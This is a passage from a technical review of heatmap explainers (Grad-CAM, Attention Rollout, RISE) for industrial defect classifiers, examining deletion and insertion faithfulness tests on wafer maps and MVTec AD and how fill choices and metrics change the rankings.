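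Liznerski and colleagues also tried explaining an ordinary one-class network using the gradient of its score with respect to the pixels. On everyday photographs, this mostly produced blobs in the middle of the image, regardless of where the odd object was.

George, Mihaylova and Anderson (2025) extend FCDD in *Explainable Deep Convolutional Multi-Type Anomaly Detection* by giving it one output grid per defect type, so that a scratch should light up only the scratch heatmap. The network learns from image labels alone and covers several products at once. They tested it on Real-IAD, which has 151,050 images of 30 objects and eight defect types that recur across objects, because the defects in MVTec AD are too closely tied to particular products. It had an image AUROC of 96.4% and a mean pixel AUROC above 93%. Foreign objects were among the harder types, with fewer examples and less consistent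 shapes.

George and colleagues define explainability as locating the anomaly in the image. This is useful on a production line, where an operator who sees a scratch highlighted in the heatmap learns where the flaw is and what kind it probably is. But the definition does not address faithfulness.

Their detector also needs defective images for training, so it is closer to a classifier than to a detector that learns from good parts only. For each defect type, its loss has the same form as FCDD's, and the gradient that raises the score shrinks as the score grows. As with a classifier, training therefore does little to make the network cover the whole defect.

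### Grad-CAM

A standard classifier doesn't produce such a heatmap, but in a convolutional network the last convolutional layers still keep a rough spatial layout. Each filter in a layer produces a feature map, a grid of values that are high wherever the filter's pattern occurs. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, chose the last convolutional layer as the best compromise, because its features are the most meaningful for the class and later layers may discard location.

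Grad-CAM computes a weight for every feature map and adds the maps up. If *F*ᵏ is the *k*-th feature map, with *Z* positions, and *y* is the network's raw score for the class, the weight is the average gradient

α*ₖ* = (1/*Z*) Σ ∂*y*/∂*F*ᵏ(*i*, *j*), summed over all positions (*i*, *j*)

and the heatmap is

*H* = max(0, Σ*ₖ* α*ₖ* *F*ᵏ)

Setting negative values to zero keeps only evidence in favour of the class. Selvaraju and colleagues found that without that step, the heatmaps sometimes covered more than the target object.

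Suppose the last layer has only two feature maps, each with four positions:

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right | Average gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *F*¹ | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| *F*² | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 | −0.1 |
| 0.2 *F*¹ − 0.1 *F*² | 0.7 | −0.2 | 0.2 | −0.3 | |
| Heatmap *H* | 0.7 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | |

The heatmap highlights the top left. If the weighted sum had been negative everywhere, the heatmap would have been blank. Jia and colleagues found blank heatmaps for some of their wafer maps, mostly those in the class None.

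Grad-CAM is fast because it needs one forward pass and part of a backward pass. Selvaraju and colleagues tested its localisation on ImageNet by keeping the pixels above 15% of the maximum and drawing a box around the largest connected area. The class or the box was wrong for 56.5% of the images, compared with 61.1% for an older gradient method, and the class was wrong for 30.4%. Because the targets were whole objects such as animals, marked by rectangles, the test offers little guidance on how well Grad-CAM outlines a hairline scratch.

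### Attention Rollout

A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and turns each patch into a token, a list of numbers that the network updates layer by layer. In each layer, every token takes in information from the others in proportions given by an attention matrix, whose rows add up to 1. An extra token that belongs to no patch, called the class token, gathers information from all the others, and the classification layer takes its final value as input.

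The attention in the last layer shows which tokens the class token drew on there, but by then each token already contains information from other patches. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed Attention Rollout to trace this mixing back to the patches. If *Ā* is a layer's attention matrix, averaged over its several attention heads, and *I* is the identity matrix, Rollout computes

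*Â* = ½*Ā* + ½*I*

for every layer and multiplies the results, with the last layer on the left. The identity matrix stands for the residual connection, by which each token carries its own content forward. The row of the product that belongs to the class token gives one value per patch, and these values form the heatmap.

Take a network with a class token C, two patches P1 and P2, and two layers. In the first layer, C gives weight 0.4 to itself and 0.3 to each patch, P1 gives 0.2 to itself and 0.8 to P2, and P2 keeps all its weight on itself. After mixing with the identity matrix, the rows of the first layer are:

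| | C | P1 | P2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.7 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| P1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| P2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the second layer, C gives 0.6 to P1 and 0.4 to P2, so its mixed row is 0.5, 0.3, 0.2. Multiplying this row by the table adds up every path from a patch to C, as *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) spells out term by term:

- P1: 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.255
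- P2: 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.395

The last layer's attention gives more weight to P1, but Rollout gives more weight to P2, because much of the information C receives from P1 came from P2.

Rollout does not depend on the class, so for a classifier with the labels "good" and "defective", it gives the same heatmap for both. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, developed a class-dependent method that combines gradients with relevance scores for each attention head and removes negative contributions. Jia and colleagues kept Rollout because it is the most direct reading of the attention matrices.

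Rollout comes from language processing. Abnar and Zuidema showed that it agreed better than raw attention with the effect of blanking out a word, which is a check against the model. Chefer, Gur and Wolf point out that it was introduced without a test on benchmarks where the correct evidence is known independently of the network. Its first results therefore concerned faithfulness to the model and did not measure localisation.

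### RISE

RISE needs no access to the inside of the network at all. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) introduced it in *RISE* for "black-box" models, where one can supply an image and read off the prediction but do nothing else. Jia and colleagues used it with these settings:

1. Draw an 8 by 8 grid and keep each cell with a probability of 0.5.
2. Enlarge the grid to the size of the image, which gives the cells soft edges, and multiply the image by this mask.
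3. Record the network's confidence in its predicted class.
4. Repeat this 4,000 times and average the masks, each weighted by its confidence.

As a formula, with *f* the confidence and *Mᵢ* the *i*-th mask,

*S*(*p*) = (1/*N*) Σ *f*(*x* ⊙ *Mᵢ*) *Mᵢ*(*p*)

where *x* ⊙ *Mᵢ* is the masked image and *N* = 4,000. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) gives a simple reading of this score. Ignoring the soft edges, and after division by the average value of the mask, it is the network's mean confidence over all the masks that leave pixel *p* visible.

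Suppose a classifier is 90% confident that a tile is defective when a chip that fits into one grid cell is visible, and 20% confident when the mask hides it. A pixel on the chip scores 0.9, and a pixel elsewhere scores 0.55 because it is visible equally often with and without the chip. If the tile has two such chips in different cells, and either is enough for 90% confidence, a pixel on a chip still scores 0.9. The other pixels score 0.725, because the mask hides both chips only a quarter of the time. The second chip therefore halves the contrast between damaged and undamaged pixels, from 0.35 to 0.175.

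The price of RISE is 4,000 forward passes per image, where Rollout needs one.

### The four networks and their explainers

Jia and colleagues compared four networks and paired each with the explainer they considered most natural for it. They also ran RISE on all four as a common reference.

| Network | Design | Weights (WM-811K version) | Explainer | What the explainer reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
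| ResNet18 with CBAM | Convolutional, with added attention modules | 11.2 million | Grad-CAM | Output of the last attention module |
| DenseNet121 | Convolutional | 7.0 million | Grad-CAM | Last block of layers |
| Swin-Tiny | Transformer with attention inside local windows | 27.5 million | Grad-CAM | Final stage |
| ViT-Tiny | Transformer with attention between all patches | 5.4 million | Attention Rollout | Attention matrices of all 12 layers |

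ResNet18 is a common convolutional network in which each block adds its output to its input. Jia and colleagues inserted an attention module, CBAM, after each of its four stages. CBAM multiplies the feature maps by factors between 0 and 1, first one per map and then one per position, so the network can suppress unhelpful features and areas. DenseNet121 has no attention module, and each layer in a block receives the outputs of all earlier layers in that block.

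ViT-Tiny splits a wafer map of 64 by 64 cells into 256 patches of 4 by 4 cells and applies attention across all of them from the first layer on. Swin-Tiny applies attention only within small windows of patches, and it shifts the windows between layers so that information can cross their borders. It also merges neighbouring patches between stages, so the grid shrinks as in a convolutional network.

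Rollout doesn't fit Swin-Tiny because it reads the class token's row, and Swin-Tiny has no class token. Its classification layer uses the average of the final grid. The attention matrices also cover only separate windows, so they don't describe paths between all parts of the image. On a wafer map, patch merging reduces the number of tokens from 256 to 64 to 16 to 4, and matrices of different sizes can't simply be multiplied together. Grad-CAM needs a grid of features, which Swin-Tiny's final stage provides.

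This makes Swin-Tiny useful for the comparison. If Grad-CAM's suitability depends on convolution, it should suit Swin-Tiny as poorly as it suits ViT-Tiny. If it depends on a shrinking spatial grid, Grad-CAM should suit Swin-Tiny about as well as it suits the convolutional networks.

### The native-readout hypothesis

Jia and colleagues' native-readout hypothesis is that an explainer gives more faithful heatmaps the closer it is to the operations by which the network decides. They count rollout as native because it reads the attention matrices that carry information to the class token. Grad-CAM estimates importance from gradients, which the network doesn't use when it makes a prediction, so they count it as a reconstruction from outside. They treat a coarse heatmap as another form of distance from the decision.

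They derived five predictions, the first of which uses deletion AUC and insertion AUC. Deletion AUC is the network's mean confidence as the top-ranked pixels are removed step by step, and a lower value means a more faithful heatmap. Insertion AUC is the network's mean confidence as those pixels are added step by step to an empty image, and a higher value means a more faithful heatmap.

- Native explainers should have a lower deletion AUC and a higher insertion AUC than explainers that reconstruct importance from outside.
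- The ranking of the networks by faithfulness should not follow their ranking by accuracy.
- The faithfulness ranking should stay the same when one retrains the networks from different random starting points.
- RISE, which bypasses the inside of every network, should make the gaps between the networks much smaller.
- Swin-Tiny should go with Grad-CAM rather than Rollout, despite being a transformer.

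The hypothesis is about the order of the networks when each has its own explainer and pixels are removed in one fixed way. It does not imply that native explainers beat RISE. Its predictions largely held on wafer maps, but on MVTec AD the order of the networks changed.

It is debatable whether Rollout is closer to the decision than Grad-CAM. Rollout averages the attention heads, although the network keeps them separate, and assumes that the residual connection always contributes exactly half. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that the network computes nothing like the final matrix product. Grad-CAM can be very close to the decision when a network averages each of its last feature maps over all positions and passes the averages to a single linear layer. The gradient is then the same at every position in a map, and Selvaraju and colleagues show that the Grad-CAM weights equal the weights of that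 layer. Summing the heatmap over all positions, before setting negative values to zero, gives the class score, apart from constants.

DenseNet121 and Swin-Tiny both average their last grid in this way. Grad-CAM therefore shows roughly the terms that the network adds up to reach its score, though normalisation steps in between prevent an exact match. It does not reliably show where in the image the evidence was. Each position in the last grid has taken in information from a large part of the image, so a high value at the top left does not guarantee that the evidence was there.

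Jia and colleagues say that their Grad-CAM networks offer no explicit signal of where information goes, but the attention modules in one of them, a ResNet18 with CBAM, multiply every position by a factor during the prediction. A map of those factors seems to be a native readout by their definition, though it doesn't depend on the class. They show such maps for one wafer but use Grad-CAM for the comparison.

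ViT-Tiny has both the most direct explainer and the finest heatmap, so an advantage over the other three could come from either. Jia and colleagues ran Grad-CAM on ViT-Tiny to help separate the two effects.

### How coarse the heatmaps are

Each of these explainers computes its scores on a grid and enlarges the grid to the size of the image. Enlarging the grid adds no detail, so its resolution limits the detail in the heatmap.

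| Explainer and network | Wafer map, 64 by 64 | Photograph, 256 by 256 |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM on Swin-Tiny | 2 by 2 grid; each position covers 32 by 32 pixels, 25% of the image | 8 by 8 grid; each position covers 32 by 32 pixels, 1.6% |
| Grad-CAM on ResNet18 and DenseNet121, standard versions | As for Swin-Tiny | As for Swin-Tiny |
| Rollout on ViT-Tiny | 16 by 16 grid of 4-pixel patches, 0.4% each | 16 by 16 grid of 16-pixel patches, 0.4% each |
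| RISE on any network | 8 by 8 grid of 8-pixel cells, 1.6% each | 8 by 8 grid of 32-pixel cells, 1.6% each |

All three networks used with Grad-CAM shrink the image by a factor of 32 before the last layer. Jia and colleagues don't state the patch size of ViT-Tiny for the photographs. The table is based on an assumed size of 16 pixels, which is usual for the pretrained version they used. With 4-pixel patches there would be 4,096 tokens instead of 256.

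On a wafer map, Swin-Tiny's Grad-CAM heatmap is interpolated from four values. Its highest point always lies towards one of the corners, unless the values are equal and the heatmap is flat. It can't peak in the middle, so it can't mark a Center pattern even if the network relies only on that pattern. It can't mark a ring along the edge either.

On a wafer map, Rollout has 256 values and Grad-CAM has four. On an MVTec AD photograph, with 16-pixel patches, Rollout still has 256 but Grad-CAM has 64. Grad-CAM therefore gains detail relative to Rollout, which goes from having 64 times as many values to four times as many, regardless of what the networks have learned. This could account for part of the change in ranking.

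Even so, all the grids are coarse for the defects in MVTec AD. The scratch on the piece of wood, 600 by 8 pixels in the original photograph, measures 150 by 2 after shrinking to 256 pixels a side, an area of 300 pixels. If it lies neatly along one row of the grid, covering it takes five Grad-CAM positions, which cover 5,120 pixels. The IoU with the mask is then about 0.06, even though the heatmap highlights the right positions. Rollout with 16-pixel patches needs ten patches, which cover 2,560 pixels, for an IoU of about 0.12. The grid size limits both scores, so they don't measure what the classifier has learned.

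Earlier layers have finer grids, but Grad-CAM is poorly suited to them. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Network Knowledge Prior Guided Learning for Data-Efficient Surface Defect Detection*, explain that Grad-CAM's averaging of the gradient over all positions does little harm in the last layer but discards the spatial detail of earlier ones. LayerCAM, one of the explainers they use, avoids this by weighting each position by its own gradient, so it can use early layers as well as late ones.

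Dong and colleagues turn each resulting heatmap into a rough mask, then train a second classifier to reproduce the mask as well as predict the label. The weight on the mask starts high and falls to zero, because the masks may be wrong. On a set of 399 photographs of electrical parts, the second network had an average precision of 100% with image labels alone, compared with 75% for a DenseNet. The method also gave more concentrated heatmaps, but this is weak evidence that the second network relies more on the defects, because it was trained to match the first network's heatmaps.

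## Testing whether a heatmap follows the model

No dataset marks the pixels that a network relies on, because nobody knows them in advance. Researchers therefore test a heatmap's faithfulness by experiment. Petsiuk and colleagues proposed the two best-known tests, deletion and insertion, in *RISE*. They wanted to avoid human annotation, which can show where the object is but not what the network used to recognise it.

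### Deletion and insertion

The deletion test replaces the pixels step by step, highest-ranked first, with a fill value such as zero, and tracks the network's confidence in the class it predicted for the untouched image. The deletion AUC is the area under this curve,

Deletion AUC = ∫ *P*(*c* | *x* without its top share *f*) d*f*, for *f* from 0 to 1

where *c* is the predicted class, *x* the image and *f* the share of pixels removed so far.

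Suppose a network is 95% confident that a wafer map shows the Center pattern. Removing the cells a quarter at a time lowers its confidence to 0.60, 0.20, 0.10 and finally 0.05. The area over each quarter is roughly the average of the confidence at its two ends, times the width of 0.25:

0.25 × (0.775 + 0.40 + 0.15 + 0.075) = 0.35

If the confidence had stayed at 0.95 to the end, the deletion AUC would be 0.95. A low AUC means the confidence fell early, so the heatmap ranked cells that the network relies on near the top.

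The insertion test starts from an image made entirely of fill and restores the pixels, highest-ranked first. If the model's confidence goes from 0.05 to 0.70, 0.90, 0.95 and 0.95, the insertion AUC is 0.76. A higher score is better. The name "deletion test" can refer to different procedures. In *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026), it removes the lowest-ranked pixels first, so a faithful heatmap gets a high score.

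### What to compare a score with

A network's confidence tends to fall once enough of the image is removed, whatever the order, so a deletion AUC of 0.35 means little by itself. The usual baseline is the AUC from removing pixels in random order with the same network, image and fill, so that only the ranking differs.

In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) tested explainers on a vision transformer that sorts breast MRI scans into three classes. When they painted patches black, a random order had a deletion AUC of 0.355, and the explainers ranged from 0.346 to 0.358. The average confidence was about one in three, almost regardless of which patches were missing. When they instead used attention masking, which makes the transformer skip the chosen patches without changing pixel values, a random order scored 0.512 and Grad-CAM 0.336. A score of about 0.34 was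 therefore no better than a random order with black patches, but much better than one with attention masking.

The deletion AUC also depends on the number of classes. A network with no evidence left may spread its confidence evenly, giving each class 0.11 with nine classes and 0.50 with two. Suppose a perfect heatmap places everything the network relies on in the first quarter of pixels deleted. With nine classes, the confidence drops from 0.95 to 0.11 and stays there, giving a deletion AUC of 0.22. With two classes, it drops to 0.50, giving a deletion AUC of 0.56, although the heatmap is just as good. A network may also move all its confidence to another class, which would leave the original class near zero however many classes there are.

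*Saliency-R1* (2026), a paper on models that answer questions about images, fixes this by rescaling the curve so that the untouched image counts as 1 and the blank image as 0. Both scores in the example then become 0.125. Jia and colleagues report unscaled values, so a score from their nine wafer classes is not directly comparable with one from a two-label task.

### The comparison on wafer maps

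Jia and colleagues trained each of their four networks on WM-811K three times, from different random starting points. They replaced one starting point for Swin-Tiny that failed to produce a usable classifier. For each trained network they drew 22 test maps from each of the nine classes, or 198 maps per run and 594 per network design. They removed cells by setting them to zero, in 20 steps of about 205 cells each.

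| Network and explainer | Balanced accuracy | Macro-F1 | Deletion AUC (lower is better) | Insertion AUC (higher is better) | Correlation with failed dies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, Rollout | 0.799 | 0.747 | 0.211 | 0.693 | 0.318 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.822 | 0.792 | 0.432 | 0.480 | 0.042 |
| ResNet18 with CBAM, Grad-CAM | 0.901 | 0.849 | 0.495 | 0.534 | 0.037 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.901 | 0.853 | 0.525 | 0.511 | 0.015 |

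ViT-Tiny with Rollout had less than half the deletion AUC of any network with Grad-CAM, and the highest insertion AUC. Swin-Tiny came second on deletion but last on insertion.

The scores vary a lot from map to map, with standard deviations between 0.23 and 0.29, so Jia and colleagues also report Cohen's *d*, the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation. For ViT-Tiny, *d* is 1.21 against DenseNet121, 1.13 against ResNet18 and 0.95 against Swin-Tiny, although their abstract gives more than 1.1 for all three. If the scores were normally distributed, a *d* of 0.95 would mean that a random ViT-Tiny score beats a random Swin-Tiny score about three times in four.

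ViT-Tiny led in every run, with averages of 0.221, 0.223 and 0.188, while no other network averaged below 0.413. The order of the two convolutional networks is less certain, because in one run ResNet18 scored 0.512 and DenseNet121 0.514.

The ranking by macro-F1 is the reverse of the ranking by deletion AUC. Jia and colleagues take this as support for their prediction that faithfulness does not follow accuracy. With only four networks, it could equally mean that weaker classifiers get better deletion scores, perhaps because they rely on fewer cells. To check this, they repeated the test on the 140 of 198 maps that all four networks classified correctly. The order stayed the same, with 0.216 for ViT-Tiny, 0.452 for Swin-Tiny, 0.499 for ResNet18 and 0.554 for DenseNet121. So ViT-Tiny's mistakes do not explain its lead, but the check cannot exclude that a weaker network may rely on fewer cells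 even when it is right.

### Results by class

ViT-Tiny had the lowest deletion AUC in eight of the nine classes. Its lead was largest for patterns with a definite place on the wafer. For Center it scored 0.073, against 0.367 to 0.476 for the others, and for Edge-Ring 0.094 against 0.553 to 0.762. For Scratch the scores were closer, at 0.348 against 0.428 to 0.596.

DenseNet121 did better than ViT-Tiny on the Near-full class, scoring 0.151 against 0.189 (lower is better). Failed dies cover almost the whole wafer in this class, so a coarse heatmap is not a disadvantage.

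The class None had the highest deletion AUC for DenseNet121 and ViT-Tiny and the second highest for the other two networks, and ViT-Tiny (0.593) barely beat Swin-Tiny (0.609). High scores for None are expected because a network can label a map None when it contains no pattern, and removing cells does not create one, so even a perfect heatmap might leave the confidence high. Without the None maps, the averages were 0.163 for ViT-Tiny, 0.410 for Swin-Tiny, 0.466 for ResNet18 and 0.482 for DenseNet121.

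### Random order, RISE and a blurred fill

Jia and colleagues ran three further comparisons on a single trained copy of each network, with 198 maps. The table gives deletion AUC throughout.

| Network | Own explainer, zero fill | Random order, zero fill | RISE, zero fill | Own explainer, blur fill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny | 0.221 | 0.480 | 0.093 | 0.693 |
| Swin-Tiny | 0.440 | 0.475 | 0.096 | 0.700 |
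| ResNet18 with CBAM | 0.486 | 0.498 | 0.091 | 0.559 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.544 | 0.508 | 0.130 | 0.681 |

Grad-CAM did no better overall than a random order on the two convolutional networks. It was ahead by 0.012 on ResNet18 and behind by 0.036 on DenseNet121. This may be because it highlighted nearly the same area in the upper left corner for every class on ResNet18, and usually one of the lower corners on DenseNet121. A Grad-CAM heatmap for a wafer map comes from a grid of only 2 by 2 values (see the previous section), so it has to peak towards a corner unless it is flat.

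The correlation between the heatmaps and the failed dies is consistent with this result. For each map, Jia and colleagues compared the ranking of the heatmap's cells with the positions of the failed dies. The average correlation was close to zero for all three networks with Grad-CAM and 0.318 for Rollout. This correlation does not test faithfulness, because a network might rely on something other than the failed dies.

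They also removed only the top 5% of cells, about 205 of them. Confidence fell by 0.36 for ViT-Tiny, 0.11 for DenseNet121 and 0.03 for the other two. DenseNet121 also had the second-largest drop when they removed 10% or 20%, although it had the worst deletion AUC over the full range. Its heatmap may rank a few important cells at the top and order the rest badly.

A heatmap that highlights the same corner for every wafer can still score well on other measures, such as stability, because it hardly changes when the wafer turns by a few degrees. Jia and colleagues measured stability by rotating, shifting or adding noise to a wafer map and comparing the new heatmap with the old one, where 1 means the two have the same pattern. DenseNet121 averaged 0.891 and ViT-Tiny 0.845.

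### Why Rollout did better

Jia and colleagues tried two other explainers on ViT-Tiny to find out where Rollout's advantage came from. Grad-CAM scored 0.492, about as badly as a random order. They conclude that the advantage comes from reading the attention matrices, not from ViT-Tiny's fine grid of patches.

That comparison may be unfair to Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM was applied to the last transformer layer, and the example heatmap, for a Center wafer, is blank. ViT-Tiny's classification layer takes only the class token as input, so the patch tokens output by the last transformer layer have no effect on the class score and their gradient is zero. If Grad-CAM used the output of that layer, its heatmaps contained no information.

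Grad-CAM can work well on a vision transformer. In the breast MRI study, Poolpol and colleagues found a deletion AUC (lower is better) of 0.336 for Grad-CAM and 0.413 for Rollout under attention masking. Grad-CAM did better partly because its heatmap depends on the class, while Rollout's does not. When they averaged the Grad-CAM heatmaps over the three classes, the score worsened to 0.475.

The other explainer used only the class token's attention to the patches in ViT-Tiny's last layer. It averaged 0.367 over three runs, between Rollout's 0.211 and Grad-CAM's 0.492. From these figures, Jia and colleagues attribute 52% of Rollout's lead over Grad-CAM on the convolutional networks to combining all 12 layers and 42% to reading attention directly. They note that making the changes in a different order would alter the split. The 52% comes from a fair comparison between two attention-based heatmaps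 from the same network, but the 42% depends on the doubtful Grad-CAM result.

### What RISE shows

With RISE, the deletion AUC of all four networks fell to between 0.091 and 0.130. No explainer could have produced such low scores if the convolutional networks had relied on cells all over the wafer, so they must have relied on a compact set of cells that Grad-CAM missed. For example, Grad-CAM highlighted the lower left corner of a Center wafer for DenseNet121, but hiding parts of the wafer map one at a time showed that the network's confidence depended on the centre.

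The scores make RISE look somewhat better than it is. RISE finds important cells by multiplying them by a mask that sets hidden cells to zero, and the deletion test also sets cells to zero. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) proved that for a linear model, no ranking has a lower deletion AUC under zero fill than RISE's. Neural networks are not linear, but using zero fill in both the explainer and the test probably helps RISE there too. Jia and colleagues did not test RISE with blur fill, so its advantage under another fill is unknown.

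### What blur fill changes

When Jia and colleagues replaced removed cells with a blurred copy of the map, keeping the networks, maps and heatmaps the same, ViT-Tiny fell from first to third. ResNet18 came first with 0.559, followed by DenseNet121 with 0.681, ViT-Tiny with 0.693 and Swin-Tiny with 0.700.

Their explanation is that blurring does not remove a compact cluster of failed dies. Each cell in the cluster takes on a mixture of its neighbours' values, most of which are also failures, so the cluster remains as a smudge. A heatmap that picks out exactly those cells then gets little credit. This is plausible and fits with all four scores going up. But they report no random order for blur fill, so it isn't clear that any of the four heatmaps beat chance with that fill.

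Jia and colleagues treat zero fill as the main test because zero already means background on a wafer map. But a real wafer has no background in the middle. Removing the dies of an Edge-Ring pattern leaves a slightly smaller disc, which looks quite normal, but removing a Center pattern leaves a disc with a hole. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this problem and advise against reading the values as absolute measures of faithfulness.

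### Images that the network never trained on

Removing pixels produces images unlike any in the training set, and a wafer with a hole in the middle is a mild example. The network's confidence may fall because the image is unfamiliar rather than because the evidence is gone. According to *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022), removing isolated pixels lowers confidence beyond the effect of the lost information.

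A random order scatters holes over the whole image, while a Grad-CAM ranking removes whole blocks. If scattered holes do extra damage, they make the random order's deletion AUC misleadingly low. Failing to beat the random order on ResNet18 and DenseNet121 would then be slightly weaker evidence against Grad-CAM, though the RISE scores still show how far Grad-CAM was from what was possible.

The shape of the removed area can also carry information. Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues (2022), in *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods*, took a small photograph of a bird that a network had classified with at least 99% confidence, giving the label "frog" a probability of at most 0.00001. They then searched for a mask that would favour "frog" and found one with an insertion AUC of about 0.71 for that label. By the insertion test, this mask is a good explanation of a prediction that the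 network never made. They propose testing a heatmap for every label. The score should be high for labels to which the network gives a high probability and low for the rest.

Insertion relies more than deletion on images unlike the training data, because it starts from an image that is all fill. Picard and colleagues measured how far each partly filled image lay from the network's training images. On average, 80% of the insertion score came from images far from the training data, while most of the deletion score came from images close to it. They also found that networks often predict a class with high confidence for an image that is entirely fill, so an image that looks empty to a person may not be empty for the network.

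### Choosing a fill for photographs

No pixel value marks part of a photograph as missing. Setting a pixel to zero makes it black if done before normalisation, and the average colour of the training data if done afterwards. A black patch on a photograph of leather looks much like a hole or a stain, so a classifier that has learned to recognise damage may stay confident that the leather is defective even after the patch has covered the real defect.

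The choice of fill value can change which heatmap ranks the pixels better, even for a simple model. Suppose a model computes the score 2*a* + *b* from two pixels with brightness *a* = 100 and *b* = 150. With zero fill, removing *a* lowers the score by 200 and removing *b* lowers it by 150, so the better heatmap ranks *a* first. If the fill is an average brightness of 90, removing *a* lowers the score by only 20 and removing *b* lowers it by 60, so the better heatmap ranks *b* first.

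Picard and colleagues found the same instability in practice when they scored more than 15 explainers on a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet. The ranking by deletion AUC changed greatly with the fill. The ranking by insertion AUC was steadier, but they think this is only because insertion gives high scores to whatever brings the strange starting image back towards normal fastest. Other researchers had proposed subtracting the deletion AUC from the insertion AUC, but this did not remove the dependence on the fill.

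The main alternatives to zero each have a weakness:

- The mean colour of the whole dataset is less extreme than black but still leaves visible patches. *What Pixels Are Enough?* uses it for its deletion test. Filling each small area with its own mean colour is gentler but often hides too little, as the experiments in *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) showed, and the smaller the areas, the less it hides.
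- A blurred copy keeps large structures. *FRInGe* (2026) blurs with a window about a tenth of the image wide, or 25 pixels for an image of 256 by 256. A scratch two pixels wide would keep only about 8% of its contrast, but the middle of a stain 100 pixels wide would not change at all.
- Inpainting computes a plausible patch from the surroundings, which avoids visible artefacts, and the authors of the review *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) use a simple version of it. Picard and colleagues object that inpainting may put the evidence back. If a network recognises a husky by the snow behind it, an inpainting program will replace the snow with more snow.

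Inpainting has the same problem on MVTec AD when a heatmap covers only part of a defect. If the heatmap marks half of a long scratch, the inpainting program may fill that half by continuing the scratch from the unmarked half.

Picard and colleagues also propose computing a blank image for each network by searching for an image that makes the inputs to its last layer zero. This removes information better than the standard fills and stays closer to the training data, but every network needs its own fill, which complicates comparisons between networks. Attention masking, which Poolpol and colleagues prefer, needs no fill but works only for transformers. Neither method would allow a test that uses the same fill for ViT-Tiny and ResNet18.

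### Replacing a region with its normal version

Anomaly detection offers another option, because a detector that redraws a part without its defect already supplies a fill. Elrashid, Deschênes and colleagues (2026) tried this on recordings of an industrial wood planer in *Toward Faithful Explanations in Acoustic Anomaly Detection*. They turned each ten-second recording into an image of frequency against time and trained autoencoders on the images from normal operation. The anomaly score is the error between the image and its reconstruction.

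To test a heatmap, they replaced the regions it highlighted with the autoencoder's reconstruction and ran the autoencoder again on the result. The faithfulness score is

*FF* = max(0, 1 − error after replacement / error before replacement)

*FF* is 0.75 if the replacement cuts the error from 0.040 to 0.010, and 0 if the error stays the same. Since the new region resembles normal sound, the modified recording should be less unusual than one with a silent gap.

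In one comparison, an autoencoder trained to fill in hidden parts of its input had more faithful heatmaps than a standard autoencoder for every explainer, although it detected anomalies slightly less well, with an average AUROC of 0.864 against 0.885 over five runs. The error map of the autoencoder trained on hidden parts, which marks where the reconstruction differs from the input, had the highest scores when only the most anomalous regions were replaced.

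The error map has an advantage in this test because it ranks regions by the same reconstruction error that the faithfulness score measures, much as RISE uses the same zero fill as the deletion test. One version of the test replaced a segment only if it overlapped an interval that experts had marked as anomalous, so that version partly measures localisation.

For MVTec AD, one could replace the cracked area of a hazelnut with intact shell reconstructed by an autoencoder, then check whether a classifier still labels the hazelnut defective. This would test the evidence for "defective" more directly than covering the crack with a black patch. The test would fail wherever the reconstruction is blurry, as it often is for toothbrush bristles.

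### How far the metrics agree

Deletion and insertion are two of many faithfulness metrics. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth et al., 2024) compared 17 explainers on 20 metrics, 11 of them for faithfulness. It used photographs, medical scans and three-dimensional data, with several network designs for each. On images, Rollout ranked third of the 17 on insertion and seventh on deletion, but second and last on two other faithfulness metrics.

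They also checked how often metrics of faithfulness, robustness and complexity agreed on an explainer's rank more closely than random ranks would. For four explainers, they did so in only about 27% of cases. The faithfulness metrics disagreed most about attention-based explainers such as Rollout. The ranks of Grad-CAM and its relatives also varied more between network designs than those of most explainers. A researcher who reports a single metric can therefore make Rollout look excellent or useless, depending on the metric, even if the measurements are correct.

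Some of this disagreement is about what a faithful heatmap should do. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that any two of three common metrics can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Two of these metrics are sufficiency, which measures how much the model's confidence drops when only the highlighted part remains, and comprehensiveness, which measures how much it drops when the highlighted part is removed.

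In the earlier example of a tile with two chips, either chip is enough for 90% confidence. A heatmap that highlights only one chip scores perfectly on sufficiency, because that chip alone gives 90% confidence, but as badly as possible on comprehensiveness, because removing it leaves the other chip, which keeps the confidence at 90%. Insertion and deletion can conflict in the same way.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the general idea of faithfulness does not determine which metric is right, so researchers have to justify their choice by the explanation's purpose. One chip may be enough for someone who wants to know why a tile was rejected, but someone who wants to repair the tile needs to see both chips and should prefer comprehensiveness or deletion.

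A metric should also rank the explainers similarly from one image to the next. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (Fresz, Loercher and Huber, 2024) checks this with a test of rater agreement from psychology. It treats each image as a rater that ranks the explainers and computes Krippendorff's α, which is 1 if all images give the same ranking and close to 0 if the rankings are random. Jia and colleagues report averages and their spread but not this agreement. If α were low for their wafer maps, the average ranking would be a poor guide to which heatmap an engineer should trust for the next wafer.

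## Scoring a heatmap against the defect mask

Deletion and insertion compare a heatmap with the model it explains. On MVTec AD, researchers can also compare the heatmap with the defect mask, which requires neither a fill nor another run of the model. They can score this comparison with several metrics, and the same heatmap can score almost perfectly on one and poorly on another.

### Four scores

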